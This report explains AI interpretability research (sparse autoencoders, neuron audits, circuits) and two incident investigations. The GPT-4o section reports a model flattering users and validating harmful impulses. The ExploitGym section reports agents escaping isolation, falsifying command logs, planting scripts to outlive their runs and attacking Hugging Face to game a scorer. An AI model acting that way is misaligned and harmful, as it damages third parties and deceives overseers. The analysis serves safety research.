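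Other results come from simplified networks. Researchers can sometimes calculate exactly how a network learns if it has no nonlinear functions between its layers. Such a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones. Developers can use some of the theory to adjust training. If they double both the step size and the number of examples per correction, and halve the number of corrections, they can expect nearly the same training path.

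Simon and his colleagues admit that the gaps are large. They "still do not know" why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. There are several candidate explanations, including the structure of the data and the way networks pack features together, but none can reliably predict the exponent for a realistic network. Developers still find most of their training methods by trial and error. The theory also aims to predict average behaviour accurately, not to give guarantees for the worst case, so even a successful version might not meet the fourth test, which requires a bound on what the system can do.

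Simon and his colleagues expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability to help each other, and they compare the first to physics and the second to biology. The comparison seems fair, and it shows why a theory of training would not be enough. A physicist who wants to know the pressure of a gas doesn't need to follow any particular molecule, but people do want to know why a particular chatbot gave a particular answer. A theory might predict what kinds of features training tends to produce, but interpretability researchers would still have to find out which ones a given network has and what it does with them.

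### Why GPT-4o began to flatter its users

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and users found the new version far too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

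OpenAI had not predicted this from its tests before the release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and most users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the new version based on the users' reactions. The company later called this the wrong decision and accepted that "We can't predict every issue."

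*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's short first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI gave a fuller account based on what had changed in training. During training, a program scores the model's responses using several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

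OpenAI published no figures for this, but an invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately could combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have 0.4 times the weight of the main signal, the honest answer wins by 1.16 to 1.06. If another signal with the same scores and weight as the ratings is added, the flattering answer wins by 1.42 to 1.32, although neither addition would have been enough alone.

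The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to "a good outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a service fails. The comparison is mostly deserved. OpenAI had good evidence that the update caused the unwanted behaviour, because the behaviour appeared with the update and the company could remove it by restoring the old model. OpenAI was much less sure which part of the update was responsible. Its "early assessment" was that the changes "may have played a part", and it described no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs-up signal, or with only that signal added.

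An explanation at that level of detail is closer to the list of likely causes drawn up after the first Comet accident than to the tank test that followed the second. Unlike de Havilland, a developer can train the same model again with one change left out. Retraining can be expensive, and several changes may interact, but the method requires no knowledge of the network's internal parts. It would still not show how the trained network represented flattery, or why rewarding pleasing answers affected unrelated conversations. The same question about why effects spread arises with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly elsewhere.

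### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) hacking exercises from the ExploitGym benchmark. Each agent had to retrieve a secret string by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into this way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers.

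Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts contained the agents' actions and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

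METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them, not to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to calculate the secret strings, but thought a scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and the solutions or records were for about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

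The agents' actions support this account independently of what they wrote about their motives. Before the attack, they had set up scripts to report on the scorer after their own runs ended, built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to break into, and practised falsifying the record of their commands. All of this makes sense if they were trying to fool a scorer. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the message board after one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. METR therefore had good evidence of what the agents hoped to gain and what set off the mass attack.

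Investigators of the Comet had to reconstruct its last flight from wreckage, whereas METR had most of the relevant record in words. But METR had no equivalent of the water tank in which those investigators tested a Comet. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended for release, and that it deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR therefore could not run the model again with solvable exercises, or with no other agents to talk to, to see whether it still attacked.

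METR's team of three had six days to review more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that made mistakes and tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. The same model powered the remaining 5% or so of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Agents had also falsified some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case that METR found was a small and obvious test.

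METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, six of which were similar to questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment and noted in the report where important redactions had occurred. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US agency that investigates air crashes. Such access and independence would make an inquiry more trustworthy but would not by themselves identify the cause of the agents' behaviour.

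METR's August report explains what the agents were after. Its largest gap is that it does not examine how training produced agents willing to go so far to get it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an investigation of that question should establish, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

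### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of what METR reported about motives came from the agents' chains of thought, which are useful because they often contain plans and admissions that the final actions don't reveal. But chains of thought are also outputs of the network, and a plausible account of a decision may not describe the computation that produced it. Suppose each of the two XOR networks from the start of this report printed "I answered 1 because the inputs differ." That would be true of both networks, but it wouldn't show that one counts the inputs and the other detects each case separately.

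A language model's written reasoning does more than such a caption, because the model reads its earlier words as it continues and they can affect what it does next. But the model also carries information forward in activations that never appear as words, so the text can be one cause of an action and still leave out a more important one. Training can make this worse if developers reward reasoning that looks sensible or harmless, because the model may learn to write such reasoning without changing how it chooses its actions. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which removes some of that pressure but doesn't guarantee that the text is complete.

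Some causes are also unlikely to appear in the text. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from the message board. An agent has no reliable memory of its training, so it could follow such a habit without being able to identify where it came from. If it wrote that it was helping its peers, it would be describing its behavior and perhaps its immediate reason, but not the origin of the habit.

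The chains of thought in this incident are still fairly good evidence of what the agents knew. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed little interest in altering their reasoning, and one suggested that nobody might be logging it. They were also frank. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." An agent trying to impress a reader would probably not have written that, so METR had reason to conclude that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds.

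The impossible exercise and the example of its peers may not have caused that agent to continue. To test the effect of the exercise, an investigator would have to run many copies of the agent in otherwise identical situations, some with an impossible exercise and some with a solvable one. If 90% joined the attack in the first group and 88% in the second, making the exercise impossible would have made little difference, even if the agents often mentioned it.

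## Identifying the parts: neurons and features

A model's written reasoning may leave out the cause of an action. The record of its activations is complete, but it is an enormous table of unlabelled numbers. To use it in an explanation, a researcher has to choose which parts of the network to study and find out what each one represents. Researchers began with neurons, the obvious choice because the network computes with them. After 2022 they mostly turned to other units, and in October 2026 they started arguing about whether that had been a mistake.

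### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The simplest way to find out what a neuron does is to run many inputs through the network, collect the ones that activate the neuron most strongly, and look for what they have in common. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. They found neurons that detect curves, and neurons in later layers that combine curves into circles or combine eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog's head. Some neurons that had looked mysterious turned out to have a simple explanation.

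Other neurons respond to several things that look unrelated, and researchers call them polysemantic. The most famous became active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret.

Polysemantic neurons make a network harder to explain and to change in a targeted way. If the cat-and-car neuron is active, a researcher can't tell from that alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car. Switching the neuron off to stop the network recognising cats may also damage its recognition of cars. And a neuron with two known meanings may have a third that nobody has noticed because the collection lacked the right pictures.

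Neurons seemed harder to interpret in language models than in image models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) reported that neurons in language models rarely seemed to correspond to clean features. The next year, Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small language model on a 14-point scale of interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

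### Five features in two neurons

The leading explanation was superposition. If each feature had its own neuron, a network could represent no more features than it has neurons. But far more features are worth representing, and most of them are absent from any one input. According to the hypothesis, a network therefore represents each feature as a direction, a pattern of activations across several neurons, and the directions of unrelated features can overlap.

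Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with two neurons that represent five concepts. If the two activations are the coordinates of a point on a sheet of paper, each concept can be an arrow from the centre, with 72 degrees between neighbours:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Car | −0.81 | 0.59 |
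| Rain | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Music | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 has a positive activation for dogs, apples and music, so anyone who studied it alone would find it polysemantic. The later layers can still recover the features. To read off a feature, they multiply each activation by the matching number in that feature's row and add the results. When only a dog is present, the readings are 1 for dog, 0.31 for apple and music, and −0.81 for car and rain. If the layers then subtract 0.31 from every reading and replace negative numbers with zero, as a ReLU neuron with a bias does, only the dog reading stays above zero.

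| What is present | Dog | Apple | Car | Rain | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and apple | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog and car | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network misses both the dog and the car and detects an apple that isn't there. Superposition therefore works only if the overlapping features seldom occur together. Errors are also easier to avoid with more neurons, because a high-dimensional space has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions. *what are polysemantic neurons* estimates that n neurons can hold roughly exp(C × n) features, where C depends on how much overlap the network can tolerate.

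Anthropic's researchers trained tiny artificial networks with more features to store than neurons. Some arranged five features in a pentagon, which proved that superposition is possible. The main example from a real network was a circuit in *Zoom In*, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, as if the network were storing it there for later use.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. "Dog" activates both neurons equally, while "car" raises the first and lowers the second. The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds to both features. But there is no superposition, because the two features' directions are at right angles and the network has as many neurons as features.

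### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition is right, researchers can't understand a network by reading its neurons one at a time, and they need a way to recover the hidden directions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first network's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the dictionary should contain.

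It takes the activations x at one point in the network, for one token. First it encodes them. Each dictionary item i has its own weights eᵢ and bias bᵢ, which give the item a strength:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Because of the ReLU, an item is either off or has a positive strength, and after training nearly all of them are off for any given token. The autoencoder then reconstructs the original activations by adding up the active items. Each item has a direction dᵢ, and c is a constant:

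x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following total as small as possible:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, training would do little to make the autoencoder find features. For example, suppose the dictionary holds the pentagon's five directions and only "dog" is present, so that x is (1, 0). The dog item with a strength of 1 reproduces x perfectly, but so do the apple and music items with a strength of 1.62 each, because their second coordinates cancel. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for the correct answer and 0.32 for the wrong one.

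The penalty also introduces errors. The autoencoder reports the dog at 0.95 instead of 1, because the lower activity reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. Many newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest items. A more serious problem arises when a dog and a car are both present. Their activations add up to (0.19, 0.59), which is exactly what an apple at a strength of 0.62 would produce. The objective favors one weak item over two strong ones, so the autoencoder will report the apple, even though this shorter description is false.

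### What autoencoders found in language models

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied the method to a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. The researchers identified features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text, among others, and people found these much easier to interpret than the model's neurons. Results from such a small model did not show whether the method would work on a commercial chatbot, and Anthropic's team worried that it would not scale.

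In 2024 Anthropic reported on features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized commercial model at the time. They included features for famous people, countries, cities and the type signatures that programmers use in code. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in both text and images. They also affected the model's answers, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature did. According to Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026), Anthropic identified millions of features in one layer of the model but acknowledged that mapping them did not explain all of the model's computations, or make it safer without further work.

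In the same year, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When its researchers replaced those activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. So the autoencoder had left out a good deal of what GPT-4 uses.

### Doubts about the dictionaries

An autoencoder's items may be readable without being the features that the network computes with. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by training autoencoders on the activations of transformers that had random weights and so had learned nothing. They scored the results with the usual measures, such as whether a language model's description of an item, written from examples, predicts where else the item is active. The random transformers scored about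 as well as trained ones.

A random network scrambles its input, but the same word still goes in as the same numbers. Structure in the text therefore lets an autoencoder find an item that is active on "Tuesday", which a language model can easily describe. This makes a high score on these measures poor evidence that a researcher has found something the network learned. Trained networks may still have real features, including abstract ones that a random network lacks.

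Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. With about 131,000 features per autoencoder, on one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both of two runs. If the autoencoders were discovering a fixed list of features, the runs should have agreed much more closely. They conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of what the network uses. Some older types of autoencoder agreed more closely between runs, so part of the disagreement comes from the method rather than the network.

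The dictionary's size also affects what it contains. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one item for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three items replaced it, including one for digits and another for strings that decode to ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. One can defend this as a choice of resolution, like having one word for snow or several, but then a network has no single correct number of features.

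Feature absorption is harder to defend. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes an item that appears to detect words beginning with S but stays off for the word "short", which activates a separate item instead. The activity penalty explains why. "Short" always begins with S, so a single item pointing halfway between the two directions can represent both. That item needs a strength of only 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ, while two items at a strength of 1 incur a penalty of 2λ. Anyone relying on the first item to catch words beginning with S would miss some of them, and would not discover this by looking at the examples that activate it.

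Researchers still use autoencoders despite these problems, even though simple baselines beat them at steering in a comparison called AxBench. The interpretability site Neuronpedia lists autoencoders for several recent open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. In 2026 Anthropic experimented with a version that summarises a whole turn of a conversation instead of one token. If networks are in superposition, there may be no better option than to keep improving autoencoders.

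### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

Cammarata challenges that condition in his essay. He was one of the researchers who presented the cat-and-car neuron as polysemantic in 2020, later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. He claims that he and others misread the early evidence, and that researchers can study neurons directly without untangling them first.

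He returned to the pictures that activate the famous neuron and looked for one thing they might have in common. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he told MIT Technology Review that the answer, a V shape, took him about five seconds to find after thousands of hours studying the model. A cat's face and the front of a car seen from an angle are both pointed.

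This explanation would be weak if it fitted only cats and cars, because people can find something in common between almost any two things. But the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A neuron that merely stored cats and cars together would not be expected to respond to pool tables. Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose or shape shared by different objects. *Feature Visualization* hinted at this in 2017, noting that neurons in the same part of the network often react to several concepts, but that these are usually still "visually similar".

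Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common. Someone who sees the neuron active still can't tell which of the two is in the picture, but the new description predicts other cases, which the label "cats and cars" could not do.

He also withdraws the circuit in *Zoom In* as an example of superposition. The car feature does connect to dog neurons, but superposition would require something later in the network to read the combination back out, and he now says nothing does. He sees ordinary generalisation and composition there instead, and knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

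### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones, then to things related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Each step was a natural extension of the last, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that training had put two unrelated things together.

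Under superposition, meanings share a neuron only because they rarely occur at the same time, so knowing one tells a researcher almost nothing about the others. Under recursive generalisation, the first meaning is a clue to the rest. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that was active for "pr", for some web addresses in base64 and for some Bengali text. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both.

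His experiments with image models are a better test than single examples. He attributes the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 to faults in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and to weak tools for examining them. When he retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes, and the neurons in the smallest ones covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one might have many for particular kinds of car. This counts against the view that small networks run out of neurons and start packing unrelated things together, since the smallest versions should then have been the least readable.

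This is good evidence that polysemantic neurons in image networks are often avoidable, but it doesn't show that superposition never happens. Even in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network, researchers who examined neurons one at a time missed curve detectors that an autoencoder later revealed. Transformers also have a bottleneck that the essay's figures on neurons don't address. In GPT-2 XL, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, each layer has 6,400 neurons but the residual stream has only 1,600 numbers. The next layer takes its input from this stream, where the neurons' contributions must overlap however clear each neuron is.

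### What "one main job" means

For language models, Cammarata's evidence is a set of audits. In GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, Hindustan Times reports that he estimates about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, he gives these preliminary figures:

| Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
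| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

A pole is the sign of a neuron's activation, either positive or negative. A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, but neurons in many recent language models multiply two quantities, so their activations can be negative too. A negative activation pushes the residual stream in the opposite direction from a positive one, so the two poles may have different functions, and the audit assesses them separately.

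Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes the results look better. If one neuron represents apologies when positive and Australian cities when negative, and both poles are clear, the audit records two successes, although the neuron represents two unrelated things. Even if 90% of poles are clear, as few as 80% of neurons might have two clear poles, because each unclear pole could belong to a different neuron.

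"One main job" means that a single recognisable concept covers the pole's strong activations. Related offshoots don't count against it, and there is no fixed cut-off below which the auditor ignores an activation. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly on stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. The neuron is also often active just before the word "boat". A tool had listed this as an unrelated job because the tool looked only at the preceding text. A generous auditor would count one job here, and a strict one might count three or four.

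Cammarata says much of this himself. The share depends on how weak the included activations are, how deep the layer is, and what counts as a single thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count separately. When he examined smaller samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but early reviewers wanted a rough number.

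The 70% figure for GPT-2 XL comes from a sample of 500 neurons, so its sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. A stricter definition of "one main meaning" could change the figure much more.

### Why 1.7% did not become 90%

Press reports compare these figures with a 2023 result from Cammarata's project at OpenAI, which found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this comparison does not show that the share has risen from 1.7% to 90%. The two projects studied different models, and the older one counted neurons rather than poles.

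In 2023, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron from examples. A model then used the description to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of other passages, and the neuron's score depended on how well the predictions matched its actual activity. A neuron with a single clear function could still score low because its description was poor or because the model predicted badly. A neuron that responded only to months could also score low if it responded far more strongly to some months than others for reasons the description didn't mention.

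The comparison between 1.7% and 70% is somewhat better because both figures are for GPT-2 XL. The whole difference must therefore come from better tools and a more lenient question. Nobody has published a breakdown of how much each contributes, but scoring the same 500 neurons by the 2023 method with today's models would provide one.

### Objections to the criterion

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objected that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The *Titanic* neuron shows why a reader might agree, since few neurons will fail to count as having a single meaning if an auditor may follow any chain of association from the *Titanic* to steam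 engines.

One way to answer this would be to mix the strongest examples from two randomly chosen neurons and ask the auditor whether the mixture has one main job. A 90% yes rate for real poles would be impressive if the auditor said yes to only 5% of these fakes, but not if it said yes to 60%. The criticism of autoencoders rests on the same reasoning, since the random transformers showed what score to expect from a network that has learned nothing.

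Christopher Potts, who works on language models at Stanford, was harsher. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report, he considered the post little more than a hunch and thought it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, thought the post gave the public an unrealistic picture. As a judgement on the October essay, Potts's remark is fair for the language-model figures, which Cammarata himself labels preliminary, but less fair for the image models, where Cammarata changed the architecture, trained networks of many sizes and put them online for others to browse.

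Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees, one of whom thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* later reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The praise may still be sincere, but outside tests are stronger evidence.

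### The technical paper and the first outside tests

Goodfire published its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. It studies a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to only a few blocks of neurons, called experts. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but they find that most have either one mode, meaning a group of related functions, or one mode that is far more important than the rest. "Most" is a more cautious claim than 90%, though they define modes more carefully, by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output.

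They also tested how well descriptions of the neurons predict their behavior. An AI agent experimented on each neuron and wrote a description, which a second model used to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. The second model was right 95% of the time when distinguishing activating passages from random text. Using the descriptions, a model could also simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. It could also write new passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

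These are real forecasts, so the descriptions are much harder to dismiss as stories made up afterwards. However, the 95% needs careful interpretation because random text is easy to rule out. A description that said only "American places" would do well for a neuron that detects Colorado, since few random passages mention any American place. False alarms are also a problem for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge wrongly expects activity in 5% of the others, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for each real case.

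The paper's third result is that most neuron activations have little effect on the loss. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If this holds generally, researchers can explain the strong activations, which are the clearest, and ignore the confusing weak ones. But a 2.9% rise is large compared with the effect of a rare ability. On a loss of 2.00, it is 0.058, more than a hundred times the change from gaining a dangerous skill needed for one token in 10,000. The weak activations might therefore matter for the rare, dangerous skills that worry safety researchers.

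*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), repeated the measurement on 23 open models. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons each model had to keep. Larger models needed a smaller share, as Goodfire's argument suggests. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group also found that Goodfire's figure leaves out a shared expert that is always on. When they ranked all the active neurons in Goodfire's model together, it needed 12% of them. The group announced a test of the 90% claim but had not published it by the end of November.

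Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, come closest to an independent confirmation. They worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for a password-cracking program and for a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. It adds the name "John" in both cases, since the program is called John the Ripper, so it looks polysemantic only if one ignores what it adds. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This supports Cammarata's claim but is not the same claim, because a neuron could add unrelated concepts in different contexts without ever adding both at once.

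Other results from 2026 differ, mostly because the studies counted different things. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control one behaviour. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to group the inputs that activate a neuron by meaning, and in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B it found about five clusters per neuron before refinement. One neuron's clusters might be causal expressions and prepositions, and as with the *Titanic* neuron, it is unclear whether those are two jobs or one.

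The descriptions also depend on the text researchers use to produce them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that interpretability was meant partly to predict what models do in situations unlike their training. A neuron that is active only for *Titanic* stories in ordinary text may do something else during a long hacking task.

The case for using neurons as parts is much better than in 2023, and researchers now have less reason to start with an autoencoder. No one has yet independently tested the 90% figure. Cammarata expects understanding to compound as researchers identify more neurons, but Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of even one. In his example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one that represents socks.

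## Tracing how the parts compute: circuits

As the XOR network showed, someone could know what every neuron or feature represents without knowing what the network computes. A claim about a circuit also covers how the parts are connected. It implies what will happen if someone interferes with a part, so an experiment can show that the claim is wrong.

### Testing a circuit by interfering with it

Suppose a researcher claims that the second hidden neuron of the counting network cancels the count when both inputs are on. To test this, she runs the network on inputs of 0 and 1, where that neuron is normally 0, but sets it to 1, its value when both inputs are on. If she is right, the output should be 1 − 2 = −1, and it is. If the neuron had no role, the output would have stayed at 1.

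Researchers call this kind of swap activation patching. They also use ablation, which means removing a part to test whether the network needs it. To test whether a proposed circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, they remove everything outside it.

The result of removing a part can depend on how it is removed. If a researcher holds the second hidden neuron at zero, the output for inputs of 0 and 1 is still 1, so the neuron seems irrelevant to that answer. If the researcher instead holds it at 0.25, its average over the four inputs, the output falls to 0.5 and the neuron seems to matter. A part can also look unimportant because other parts compensate when it is gone. One ablation is therefore weak evidence, and a circuit claim is much more convincing if it correctly predicts the results of several different interventions.

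### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known full account of a trained network is of a small transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 30, the sum is 130, so the right answer is 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it then answered almost all the others correctly. It has one layer, with 512 neurons and four attention heads (units that each move information between positions).

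The network turned out to treat addition as rotation. It represents each number as a point on a circle, much as a clock face represents the hours. For a frequency k, the number a sits at an angle of 2πka/113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding b means turning further round the circle, and a full turn takes care of subtracting 113. The network gets the combined angle from a rule of school trigonometry. If α is the angle for a, and β is the angle for b, then

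cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β,

and a similar rule gives the sine. The output weights then compare the combined angle with the angle for every candidate answer c. Leaving aside some differences in weighting, the score for c is

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For 100 and 30, four of the candidates score as follows (totals use unrounded values):

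| Frequency k | c = 17 (right) | c = 18 | c = 25 | c = 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

When c is 17, a + b − c is exactly 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. One frequency would not be reliable enough, since at k = 14 the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998. But a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another. No wrong answer has a higher total across the frequencies than the answer 33, whose total is only about half that of the right answer.

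Nanda and colleagues tested this account and found that the formula with five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all pairs and candidate answers. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

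They also located ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, that the output weights use to compute the answer. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. A wrong account seems unlikely to pass all these tests.

Knowing the circuit also let the researchers track how it formed during training. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the training data. It developed the rotation method over the next 8,000 passes, while its performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. That performance then improved sharply as training removed the memorised answers. Test scores alone would not have revealed the method's gradual development. Even so, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the sharp improvement would come.

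### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks do the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59. Both represented the numbers as points on circles. The kind with ordinary attention used the method above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The kind whose attention gave every position the same fixed weight used a different method, the Pizza.

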